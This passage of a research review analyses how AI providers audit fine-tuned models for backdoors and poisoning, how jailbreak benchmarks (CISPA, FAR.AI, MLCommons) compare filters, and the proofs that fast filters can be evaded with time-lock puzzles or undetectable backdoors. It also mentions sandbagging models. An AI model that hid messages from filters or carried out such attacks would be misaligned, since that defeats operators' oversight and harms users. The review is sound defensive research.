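Egler and colleagues tested the agent on 13 fine-tuned GPT models in over 1,400 audits. Eight models reproduced published attacks, such as planting a backdoor, hiding a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, or teaching a model to communicate in code. The other five were trained on harmless datasets. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged nothing in most of the hostile datasets. In the dataset that hid a few bad examples among many ordinary ones, it flagged some of the ordinary examples and none of the bad ones.

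### More tools did not always help

The researchers ran 20 audits of each model with each set of tools, which gave 160 audits of hostile models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the share of hostile-model audits in which the agent caught the model, at three false positive rates.

| Tools | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewing data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
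| Viewing data, questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Viewing data, questions, standard benchmark | 1.9% | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| Viewing data, questions, tailored benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| Viewing data, questions, summaries | 41.9% | 43.7% | 51.1% |
| Viewing data, questions, tailored benchmark, summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus programs | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

An agent with the fullest set of tools caught 56.2% of hostile models at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 23.1% for an agent that could only view the data. But an agent that could view the data and question the models did worse than one that only viewed the data, probably because it found faults in harmless models too. This raised their scores, so keeping false positives rare required a threshold that many hostile models didn't reach.

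The last two rows suggest that the 56.2% figure is fragile. At a 1% false positive rate, adding programs seems to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at a 5% rate it makes almost no difference. With only 100 harmless audits, 1% is a single audit, so a few unusually high scores for harmless models can change the result drastically. The true false positive rate at the chosen threshold could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 5%, and it could be quite different on real customers' jobs, since the harmless audits covered only five datasets. A provider that wanted hardly any false alarms would have done better with the tailored benchmark and no summaries or programs.

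*AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark that tests auditing agents on 56 models with hidden behaviours, found a similar problem with tools. The tools often produced relevant evidence that the agents failed to use. Some of the raw output was too long and noisy for the agents until the researchers filtered it.

With all its tools available, the agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time. It did worst when the training examples had no visible connection to the behaviour they taught. Egler and colleagues also tried to distract the agent with misleading training data and failed, but they expect a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

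### How many alarms would be real

OpenAI reported in April 2024 that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the previous August. Suppose that a provider runs 100,000 jobs and 100 of them are hostile (an invented share). At the reported rates, the agent would produce these results:

| | Hostile jobs | Harmless jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 56 | 999 |
| Not flagged | 44 | 98,901 |

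The share of alarms that are real is

56 / (56 + 999) ≈ 5.3%

or about one in nineteen. Better detection alone would help only a little. An agent that caught all 100 hostile jobs would still be right in only one alarm out of eleven. If the agent instead kept its present detection rate and cut false positives to 0.1%, more than a third of its alarms would be real. Showing that an agent is that accurate would take roughly 3,000 harmless audits without a single false alarm.

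Blocking every flagged job automatically would therefore punish mostly innocent customers. Existing checks already cause complaints. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer reports that a dataset that had passed the safety tests later failed them with the same settings. A reply said that OpenAI had released an update to prevent this. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, another customer describes a training file that OpenAI rejected as unsafe, although OpenAI's public moderation tool had flagged nothing. That may have been a false alarm, but a check that looks for patterns across examples would sometimes be right to reject such a file.

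The alarms are more useful for deciding which jobs to examine more closely. An audit with only the dataset and questions takes several minutes and costs about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the fine-tuning jobs in the study. A provider could then audit the flagged jobs more thoroughly. In the study's more thorough audit, a supervising agent read the reports of ten separate audits, investigated further and gave a final score. With the same two tools, this method caught 49.4% of hostile models with no false positives, compared with 5.6% for a single agent. At roughly $10 or more per job, it would cost at least $10,000 to audit the 1,055 flagged jobs and at least $1 million to audit all 100,000. But the second audit would miss some of the 56 hostile jobs, and it might repeat some false alarms because the same features of a harmless dataset could trigger them again.

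People could review the remaining alarms, using the agent's report to repeat the exchanges that led to each score. At 20 minutes each, even all 1,055 alarms would take about 350 hours. Until the review was finished, the provider could hold the model back or release it behind stricter filters. None of these steps would catch the 44 hostile jobs that the agent had missed.

### Safeguards weakened by accident

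Some false alarms involve models that do behave unsafely, even though the customer meant no harm. The agent got one model, fine-tuned on a public collection of general instructions and answers called Alpaca, to comply with a harmful request that the original model had refused. Another, trained on text in Kashmiri, sometimes failed to refuse, though its answers weren't very useful. Egler and colleagues count high scores for such models as false positives because the datasets were harmless, but a provider that cares mainly about how a model behaves might prefer to stop or repair them. Other alarms were simply mistaken. For example, the agent gave high scores to a model trained on real data about proteins and disease because it misclassified the data as containing false medical information.

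Accidental weakening is common enough that other researchers have studied it separately. The 2023 study that Stanford HAI describes also found it. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that attacks succeeded more often on two small open models after they were trained on harmless mathematics, sentiment or programming data. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) argues that most well-meaning developers probably don't know that fine-tuning has made their models less safe.

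*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several explanations for why harmless fine-tuning data can weaken refusal. Refusal may depend mainly on the first few tokens of an answer and on a small share of the model's parameters, so training for an unrelated task can disturb it. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier researchers weakened a model's safety by selecting harmless examples that resembled harmful ones in the model's internal representations. An attacker could do the same, and a filter for toxic text would not remove these examples.

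*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* scores each fine-tuning example by its likely effect on the model's safety, and *DataShield* (2026) filters out examples that would weaken it. Neither method depends on the customer's intentions, so both could help with careless customers as well as malicious ones.

### Safety data and filters at use

A provider can also try to preserve refusals during training by mixing its own safety examples into the customer's data. These examples typically pair harmful requests with refusals, as *Antibody* (2026) describes. *Unforgotten Safety* treats the loss of refusals as forgetting and adapts methods that help a network keep old skills while it learns new ones. An and colleagues change the training objective to act on individual tokens so that it can respond to harm hidden inside an example.

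These methods don't need an alarm, so a provider doesn't have to choose which customers to block. It is less certain how long the protection lasts. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) tested six defences meant to make safeguards resist harmful fine-tuning, and most weakened as training continued. The attacker in their tests had a copy of the model and could train it without limit. A provider can limit the length of training on its own service, so the result is weaker evidence against using such defences there.

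Filters around the finished model can work even if the provider doesn't know what the customer taught it. They protect especially well against accidental weakening, because the customer isn't trying to hide anything. A hostile customer can train the model to disguise its answers, which is harder to do by prompting alone. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one published attack on GPT-4 got past a combination of data screening, extra safety data, testing after training and output filters.

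### Later audits

Newer methods try to get a fine-tuned model to describe what it has learned. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a model to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter, a small set of extra parameters, that made the copies report those behaviours when asked. A provider could attach the same adapter to a customer's model.

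The adapter was tested on nine models that had covertly learned to answer harmful requests in code. A program condensed each model's reports into five guesses about its hidden behaviour, and one was right in 57.8% of runs. The method succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. On the AuditBench models, an agent with the adapter identified 59% of hidden behaviours, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

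The 57.8% figure is close to Egler and colleagues' 56.2% but measures something different. All nine models were hostile, so the test couldn't measure how often the adapter would wrongly flag a harmless one. A separate test suggests that false positives could be a problem. The adapter reported deliberate underperformance in 33.0% of answers from two models trained to underperform, and in 15.8% of answers from models without that training.

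Researchers are also comparing models' internals before and after fine-tuning to find backdoors. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) found no single method that resisted every evasion they tried.

### Restricting access

A provider can avoid much of the problem by offering fine-tuning to fewer customers or on fewer models. OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had never used the service, and on 2 July it excluded those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. Their fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models, which it will do on 14 January for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. OpenAI's notice gives no safety reason, so the closure isn't evidence that the company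 thought its checks had failed.

By contrast, Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o in early 2026 and said it would be the only provider from April. That month, Microsoft (2026) also made fine-tuning of o4-mini, a reasoning model, cheaper and available in more regions. These are older models too, and in June Microsoft listed GPT-4.1 for retirement in October.

Amazon offers a narrower way to fine-tune Anthropic's models. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) called Bedrock, Amazon's AI platform, the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS still listed Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as available for fine-tuning, alongside mostly Amazon models.

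Limiting fine-tuning to older models reduces the harm a hostile customer can do, because the altered model is less capable. It also prevents businesses from adapting the strongest models to their own work. It has no effect on open models, which anyone can download and fine-tune without a provider checking the data.

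## Three comparative tests of safeguards

Most tests of filters cover one kind of attack or one company's system. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 each ran many attacks against several systems under the same conditions. A team led by researchers at CISPA, a German security research centre, added separate filters to older models. FAR.AI attacked commercial systems with all their safeguards running, and MLCommons attacked open models that had no filters.

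### Ten published attacks against six filters

In the CISPA study, Xin and colleagues took their 417 harmful prompts from five public collections and removed near-duplicates. They ran ten published attacks on seven models, but never all ten on the same model. Five of the models were small and open, and the other two were GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o.

The researchers tested six filters separately. Llama Guard is a guard model, while PromptGuard and InjecGuard detect manipulative instructions. GradSafe uses a model's gradients, which show how its parameters would have to change to produce a given answer. The others were OpenAI's moderation tool and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model used as a filter. The last column of the table gives each filter's lowest and highest detection rates for requests across eight attacks on GPT-4 Turbo.

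| Filter | Plain harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Attack requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% | 97% to 100% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% | 93% to 100% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% | 0% to 97% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% | 39% to 100% |
| OpenAI moderation tool | 77% | 5% | 1% to 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% | 24% to 100% |

Xin and colleagues conclude that at least one filter can detect nearly every attack. PromptGuard's detection rates seem to support this best, but it also flagged all the harmless prompts, so it couldn't be used in practice.

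Without PromptGuard, the conclusion depends mainly on o3, which wrongly flagged about 58 of the 417 harmless prompts. These prompts were written to resemble harmful ones (one asked how bomb technology had evolved), so o3 would probably flag a much smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary traffic. But it would still block about one in seven legitimate questions on such subjects, including those from historians and doctors. It also took about seven seconds per exchange and cost $9,600 per million exchanges.

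Llama Guard would be easier to deploy because it took a fraction of a second and flagged only 6% of the harmless prompts. But it missed 61% of the requests in one attack. An operator could run both filters and block anything that either one flagged. The false positive rate on these prompts would then be between 14% and 20%, depending on how much the two filters' false positives overlapped. An operator also has to choose filters before knowing which attack will come, so it is only somewhat reassuring that at least one filter detects each attack.

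The attacks were not a hard test for filters, since their inventors had mostly designed them to overcome a model's refusals. The attack that worked best on GPT-4 Turbo without a filter, with a success rate of 97%, was among the easiest to detect. Llama Guard, InjecGuard, o3 and OpenAI's tool each flagged all of its requests. An attacker who could see a filter's verdicts and revise the requests might do much better.

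Some of the published figures also can't be right. PromptGuard flagged 99% of the requests in one attack on GPT-4o, yet the study reports that 29% passed both the input and output checks. Errors like this don't change the broad pattern, but they make small differences between filters unreliable.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports FAR.AI's July test of four commercial systems. FAR.AI started with 67 techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which can be combined into more than 100 million attacks. All were static, meaning the attacker writes every message in advance and never revises it in response to the system.

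A program picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer picked another 500. Language models generated 360 harmful requests, which the researchers reviewed. The requests were split equally among five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions with no stated motive, and the other half included an explicit harmful aim.

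To save money, they tested the combinations in three stages. A combination had to work on at least half of 8 requests in a field, then on at least half of 24 others, and finally on at least 75% of all 72. Any combination that passed the last stage in at least one field counted as a universal jailbreak.

| System | Random combinations that passed | Expert combinations that passed | Average cost of finding one at random |
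|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 1,000 | 0 of 500 | over $14,200 |

Many of the 385 expert combinations that worked on Grok shared techniques, so they represent fewer than 385 separate weaknesses. The expert's choices mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search, but more reliably. Grok also answered 15 of the 180 technical questions without any attack when the researchers asked each one ten times. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered one, and Claude Fable 5 answered none.

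The zeros are good evidence that working combinations are rare on the two stronger systems, but they don't show that none exist. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, a tester can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. Out of 100 million possible combinations, up to about 300,000 could still work.

### What it costs to find a jailbreak

The figures of $58 and $278 are averages, the money spent on a system divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. They imply that the random search cost about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding and confirming the first:

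cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried × adjustment for near-duplicates

The attacker first tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it fails on more than half. Confirming a survivor takes 103 attempts in all. If a share s of combinations survive, the average number of attempts per combination is

8 + s × (103 − 8)

As an invented example, suppose each attempt costs $0.02, a tenth of the combinations survive, one in 50 is universal, and the adjustment is 1.5. The average combination then takes 17.5 attempts, and the expected cost is 0.02 × 17.5 × 50 × 1.5, or about $26. The adjustment raises the cost when the successes are variants of one idea, because there are fewer separate weaknesses to find.

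Outside biology, this method gave $102 to $206 per field for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, gives $24 for cyberattacks on Grok, compared with $206 by this method. The lower figure is probably another simple average. An attacker who skipped the first stage would pay several times as much, up to $6,200 for cyberattacks on Gemini, but the systems would rank in the same order. All these estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they exclude the cost of building it.

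The formula would divide by zero for a system with no universal jailbreaks, so the researchers assumed about three successes, the upper limit at 95% confidence when a search finds none. FAR.AI's press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), puts the lower bound at $14,200. The technical report gives the same figure for every field in which the search found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. A search ten times as large that still found nothing would have raised the bound about tenfold. The bound therefore reflects how much FAR.AI searched, and can't show whether Claude Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol.

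### Attacks that adapt to the target

Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target because each one needs its own series of queries to the live system, which is practical for a few requests but not for 1,500 combinations and hundreds of requests. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* reports that Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, described the test as deliberately easier than the hardest possible one.

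This omission matters most for the two systems that passed, because adaptive attacks can still work where static ones stop making progress. AI Frontiers reported on 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with cyberattacks in response to a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute instead measures how long experts take to break a system. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about that work, Davies says that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, but that testers eventually broke every system. Seven hours of an expert's time would usually cost far less than $14,200. Those were different models, so the comparison shows only that a bound based on random search may not hold for a skilled attacker.

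All four developers have since released newer models, and safeguards can change quickly. In August, F5 Labs, part of a security company, gave Grok 4.5 the lowest score on its security index, 45.20, while Claude Fable 5 scored 98.01. In a later edition, *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 ranked third with 93.31. The FAR.AI ranking is therefore a poor guide to Grok's present safeguards, although F5's index measures something different.

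Newer models also appear in the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched on 1 December. Gray Swan also tests models privately for AI developers, but says it pays for the public tests itself and controls what it publishes. The tracker's procedure differs from FAR.AI's. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, in the tracker's tests, safeguards against chemical and biological misuse still weaken under sustained pressure.

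### MLCommons and the resilience gap

Maple and colleagues tested three small and five large open models for MLCommons in October 2026. Their main measure, the resilience gap, is the drop in the share of safe answers when an attack is added to the same requests:

resilience gap = safe answers to plain requests − safe answers under attack

Across all eight models this was 88.92% − 81.35%, or 7.57 percentage points. The three small models had an average gap of about 21 points. If every model counted equally, the five large ones must have averaged about zero:

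(8 × 7.57 − 3 × 21) / 5 ≈ −0.5

The overall figure therefore describes neither group well. Three of the large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, gave fewer unsafe answers when attacked than when given plain requests.

Maple and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, but their results can't distinguish between them. A model may fail to interpret a disguised request and give a harmless answer by accident. It may also detect the form of a jailbreak and refuse regardless of the content. Or it may give a harmful answer in a disguised form that the judge can't read. Requests in coded or slightly altered text got unsafe answers only 12% to 15% of the time, compared with about 36% for role-play, which fits all three explanations.

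The gap also varied by subject. The share of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% to 16.67% for violent crime but fell from 20.31% to 17.67% for sexual content. Each subject had only 24 plain requests, or 192 answers from the eight models, so the 1.56% is three answers. The fall for sexual content is small enough to be due to chance.

The gap is informative only alongside the unsafe-answer rate and some measure of how useful the model is. A model that answered half of all harmful requests both with and without an attack would have a gap of zero but still be unsafe. A model that refused every request would also have a gap of zero, but it would be useless.

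### Errors of automated judges

FAR.AI and MLCommons both used language models to judge the answers and checked those judges against human labels. FAR.AI's judge tended to be too lenient, while the MLCommons judge tended to be too strict. On 600 labelled answers, FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and counted 2.3% of failed ones as successes. On its own labelled sample, the MLCommons judge missed 16.4% of unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of safe ones.

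FAR.AI's error rates were originally 28.5% and 2.9%, but fell after reviewers rechecked the 84 answers where the judge and the human labels disagreed. The reviewers didn't recheck answers where the two agreed, so the review could reduce the measured error but never increase it.

The misses make the 75% threshold stricter than it appears. At the average miss rate, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests to score 75%:

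0.75 / (1 − 0.236) ≈ 0.98

In biology the judge missed a third of the successes, so even a perfect jailbreak would score about 67% on average and usually fail to count as universal. The real effect of these misses must be smaller, because the researchers found ten universal jailbreaks in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The judge may miss fewer of the detailed answers that the best jailbreaks produce. Even so, there are probably more universal jailbreaks than reported, and the lack of any in biology is weaker evidence than it seems.

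The human labels behind the MLCommons judge are less certain. Nine people labelled the first 40 answers and mostly agreed on whether each was unsafe, but one person labelled nearly all of the other 819. If the judge made errors at the same rates with and without an attack, it would shrink the resilience gap:

measured gap = true gap × (1 − share of unsafe answers missed − share of safe answers flagged)

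The judge flagged 11.08% of all answers to the benchmark's plain requests, so it can't have flagged more than 11.08% of the safe ones. With a miss rate of 16.4%, the true gap would be between about 9 and 10.4 points. But answers to jailbreaks often have unusual formats that are harder to judge. If the judge wrongly flagged more of the safe answers under attack, some of the measured gap could come from its errors.

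### Why the figures can't be ranked

| | Xin and colleagues | Timm and colleagues | Maple and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Older models with one separate filter | Commercial systems with their own safeguards | Open models without filters |
| Attacks | 10 published attacks | 1,500 combinations of 67 techniques | 11 attacks |
| Subjects | 10 categories of misuse | Weapons, explosives and cyberattacks | 11 hazards, including hate and defamation |
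| Main result | Share of harmful requests and answers flagged | Number of attacks that work on at least 75% of requests in a field | Share of answers that are unsafe |

The choice of measure alone can reverse a ranking. Suppose that 100 attacks each work on 70% of requests to model A, while on model B one attack works on 80% of requests and the other 99 never work. Model A has no universal jailbreaks under FAR.AI's definition, and model B has one. But the average success rate is 70% for model A and 0.8% for model B.

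The tests' judges also have different error rates. If 20% of a set of answers were actually harmful, FAR.AI's judge would label about 17% as harmful and the MLCommons judge about 47%, based on the error rates in their human-labelled samples. Even two versions of the MLCommons benchmark aren't comparable. The gap was 19.8 points in an earlier version, but that version used different models, requests, attacks and judges, so the lower figure in 2026 isn't evidence of progress.

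Rankings can also change when the same researchers test the same models in two ways. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's test of 15 closed models. When attackers could continue the conversation after a refusal, their success rate on Gemini 3 Pro rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly against single messages but best in longer conversations, where attacks succeeded about 8% of the time.

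### Evidence about layered filters

The CISPA study shows most directly what a filter adds to a model. It also shows that two checks by the same filter can miss the same exchanges. In one attack on GPT-4 Turbo, Llama Guard missed 61% of the requests and 23% of the answers. If these misses were independent, about 14% of the exchanges would have passed both checks, but 21% did. The output check still caught most of the exchanges that passed the input check.

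FAR.AI tested each system's layers together, so its main results can't show which layer stopped an attack. Its results for plain harmful requests give some indication. Gemini blocked at least 97% of the biology requests before the model wrote anything, and Grok blocked more than 80%. The random search found no universal jailbreaks in biology on either system. It did find them in all four other fields, where Gemini blocked no more than 3% of requests at this stage.

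This pattern suggests that early blocking helps, but other results fit it less well. Grok blocked 39% of chemical weapons requests early, yet chemical weapons were its cheapest field to break by the first-jailbreak estimate. GPT-5.6 Sol blocked at most 20% early in three of the five fields and still had no universal jailbreaks there, so its refusal training or later checks must have stopped the attacks. Timm and colleagues credit the two strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences. This is plausible, but testing it would require running the same attacks with individual layers switched off, which only the developers can do.

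The MLCommons benchmark measures only the innermost layer, the model's own refusals. Under attack, roughly one answer in five is unsafe, which gives an idea of how much is left for filters to catch. Maple and colleagues expect models with filters to do better, and filtered systems built on more resistant models to do best, but have not yet tested either prediction.

### What researchers disclose

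Xin and colleagues printed examples of the prompts they tested, reasoning that the attacks were already public. FAR.AI and MLCommons withheld the details of their attacks. Maple and colleagues give two main reasons for doing so: publishing working prompts or code would make misuse easier, and developers could train models to resist those particular attacks, which would raise the models' scores without making them much safer.

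Because nobody can take back a published result, MLCommons considered the worst realistic harm each release could cause. It also withheld each model's results for individual hazards because it couldn't yet give them reliable margins of error. Approved auditors can examine the full evidence, but most readers have to trust the published totals. FAR.AI gave the affected companies an unredacted report before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established researchers.

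Independent researchers who find a jailbreak have fewer ways to report it. In the AI Frontiers article, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with a formal reporting process. Both companies require a confidentiality agreement for chemical and biological jailbreaks, and Anthropic's covers even problems it has already fixed. Barton-Cooper says he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI in October 2025, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

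Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers describe their findings in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They also want an independent body to grade reports and pass them to every affected developer and to governments. Their proposal is based on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. Both Barton-Cooper and Gleave work for organisations that do AI safety research, so they have an interest in being able to publish, but a shared channel would also help developers whose models have the same weakness.

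A delay before publication protects the public only if someone can fix the problem in that time. A company can update the filters on a model it hosts, but it can't update every downloaded copy of an open model. Publishing a working attack on open models, like the eight that MLCommons tested, may therefore never become safe.

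## Proofs that some filters must fail

The comparative tests show how often particular filters missed particular attacks, but not whether a better filter could have caught them all. Some researchers have tried to answer that question with proofs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, July 2025) proves that there are language models that no fast input filter can protect. The proof relies on a cryptographic tool called a time-lock puzzle.

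### Time-lock puzzles

A time-lock puzzle is a locked message that anyone can open, but only by doing a set amount of computation. Making one is quick. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner proposed the best-known version in 1996 as a way of sending messages to the future. The solver receives two numbers, n and r, and squares r again and again, t times in all, each time keeping only the remainder after division by n:

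solution = r^(2^t) mod n

The maker has a shortcut because they know the two secret primes, p and q, whose product is n. Anyone who knows these primes can replace the huge exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

Suppose p is 5, q is 11, r is 2 and t is 10, so n is 55. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 40 to get a remainder of 24, then divides 2^24 by 55 and also gets a remainder of 16. The shortcut saves no work with numbers this small. But if the primes had hundreds of digits and t were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings and the maker only a few thousand multiplications.

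Using more computers doesn't help the solver much, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. Cryptographers have worked on the problem for decades and believe there is no shortcut for people who don't know the primes, but nobody has proved it. A quantum computer could break this puzzle, which dates from 1996. Newer puzzles may resist one, but Ball and colleagues leave open whether their proof, which uses the 1996 puzzle, extends to them.

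### The theorem on input filters

The theorem concerns an operator who puts an input filter in front of a powerful model that it doesn't trust. For any source of varied harmless prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts such that no fast filter can do much better than guessing which source a prompt came from. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the model. If the model can do about t steps of computation for each token, the filter's running time has to grow more slowly than t^ε, for some ε between 0 and 1.
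- The filter can't look inside the model while it is in use. Its developers may send the model test prompts while they train the filter.
- Harmless prompts are varied, and a fairly simple program can generate them.
- The filter has to let most harmless prompts through. Otherwise it could just block everything.
- Nobody can open a time-lock puzzle much faster than its maker intended.

The theorem applies only to filters that are far faster than the model. If ε were 0.5 (an invented value, since the theorem guarantees only that some value exists), it would cover filters that took well under a million steps when the model took a trillion. It would not cover a filter with a hundredth of the model's computation, but that filter still couldn't solve a puzzle that took the model all its time, if squaring is as slow as cryptographers believe.

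The proof depends on the variety of harmless prompts. People word similar requests differently, and the proof treats their word choices as a string of random digits. A locked message also looks like random digits to anyone who hasn't opened it, so it can replace them without making the prompt look unusual. The model in the proof recovers the digits, unlocks the message and follows it. A filter that could spot such prompts could also tell a locked message from random digits without opening it, which contradicts the last assumption. A message couldn't be hidden this way if a service accepted only a hundred fixed questions.

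Two related theorems cover models that help attackers who either share a secret key with the model or use the model's public key. A filter can then fail even if it runs for longer than the model. A backdoor planted through poisoned training data might give a model such a key, so these theorems matter most to operators who use models that someone else trained.

Filters that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them can also fail. Ball and colleagues show that if a watermark (a hidden mark that identifies a text's origin) can survive a certain kind of editing, then so can a hidden message, so a filter limited to that kind of editing can't reliably remove the message.

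### The theorem on output filters

The theorem on output filters covers filters that use more computation than the model, and it applies to exchange classifiers too. For any model whose answers are varied enough, there is a second model, about as fast, that gives harmful answers no such filter can distinguish from the first model's. The filter must still run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), which restates the theorem, explains that a filter without this limit could break the cryptography.

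The theorem's strength depends on its assumptions about harm. It uses a "harmfulness oracle", a function that scores how harmful each answer is. The model and the filter may have been trained on examples of its scores, but neither can query it while in use. The proof relies on a specially chosen oracle and model, and this oracle can recognise harm hidden in puzzles that no filter has time to solve.

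Ball and colleagues interpret the oracle as the world, since the harm in a plan may become clear only when someone carries it out. Their example is an AI-written business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers. The theorem fits such cases better than it fits instructions for making a weapon, because someone who wants those instructions must be able to read them, and a filter with the same knowledge could usually detect them too. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise.

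An operator can also reduce hidden harm without recognising it. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) combine several models and give no answer when the models disagree too much. The combined system is almost as safe as the safest models, even if the operator doesn't know which those are. But this works only if the safe models tend to give similar answers. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the system declines to answer so often that it becomes less useful.

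### From some model to a real one

The researchers proved that at least one model defeats every fast filter, and they designed that model to find and open time-lock puzzles. A company's chatbot might be unable to open such a puzzle, or might open it and refuse the request inside. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) overstates the theorem by saying that it shows any filter with fewer resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities.

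Ball and colleagues admit that their model is contrived, but argue that weaknesses cryptographers once considered artificial have repeatedly led to real attacks. In 2016, for example, a thief used a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical to steal more than $60 million from programs running on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. This example doesn't show how often contrived weaknesses lead to real attacks, and theoretical flaws that nobody exploited are easier to forget.

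*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* gave more direct evidence in October 2025, reporting that attackers could exploit the gap in computation between filters and models on four commercial chatbots. In separate tests of 14 filters, a large reasoning model caught all of these attacks but took about 70 times as long as a fast classifier. The attacks show that an ordinary model can already act on messages that a fast filter fails to interpret. They don't confirm the theorem, because they have no formal connection to it and don't use real time-lock puzzles.

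### Filters outside the assumptions

A linear probe reads the protected model's activations, so the theorem on input filters doesn't cover it. If the model decodes a hidden message, the contents may show up in its activations, where a probe could detect them. But the probe can still fail, because it detects only what it was trained to recognise.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), an earlier paper that Goldwasser also worked on, describes backdoors that no efficient test can find, in some cases even with complete access to the model. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that the result has two versions. If inspectors can only send inputs and see the outputs, an attacker can hide a backdoor in any kind of model. If they also have every weight and all the training data, the 2022 proof covers only one much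 simpler kind of model and relies on a further cryptographic assumption. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024), Kalavasis and colleagues extended backdoors that stay hidden from people who can see the weights and architecture to obfuscated neural networks, whose workings have been deliberately scrambled, and then to language models. Inspecting a model's internals is still a reasonable defence, but it isn't guaranteed to find a backdoor.

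The main theorem also doesn't apply to a filter as powerful as the model, because such a filter has time to solve the puzzle. That brings back the objection that the operator could use the filter as the main model, and Ball and colleagues also ask who would make sure that the filter itself was safe. One answer is that judging a request is a narrower task than answering it, so an operator might trust a model as a filter before trusting it to answer users. But running such a filter on every message could double the cost of the service.

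A cascade would use less computation, but the theorem's problem returns if the first stage is a small text classifier, because the classifier can't distinguish a well-hidden request from an ordinary one and so never passes it to the larger filter. This is a reason to use a probe for the first stage, in addition to the computation it saves.

An older theorem also has exceptions. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *LLM Censorship* (2023) that a filter can't reliably block coded answers if it reads only the answers and doesn't know which codes the user can read. Any answer might then be a disguised version of any other, so the filter would have to block everything or nothing. They acknowledged that this proof doesn't cover filters that also read the request, as exchange classifiers do, and that they hadn't considered filters that use a model's internals.

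### Harmful wholes from harmless parts

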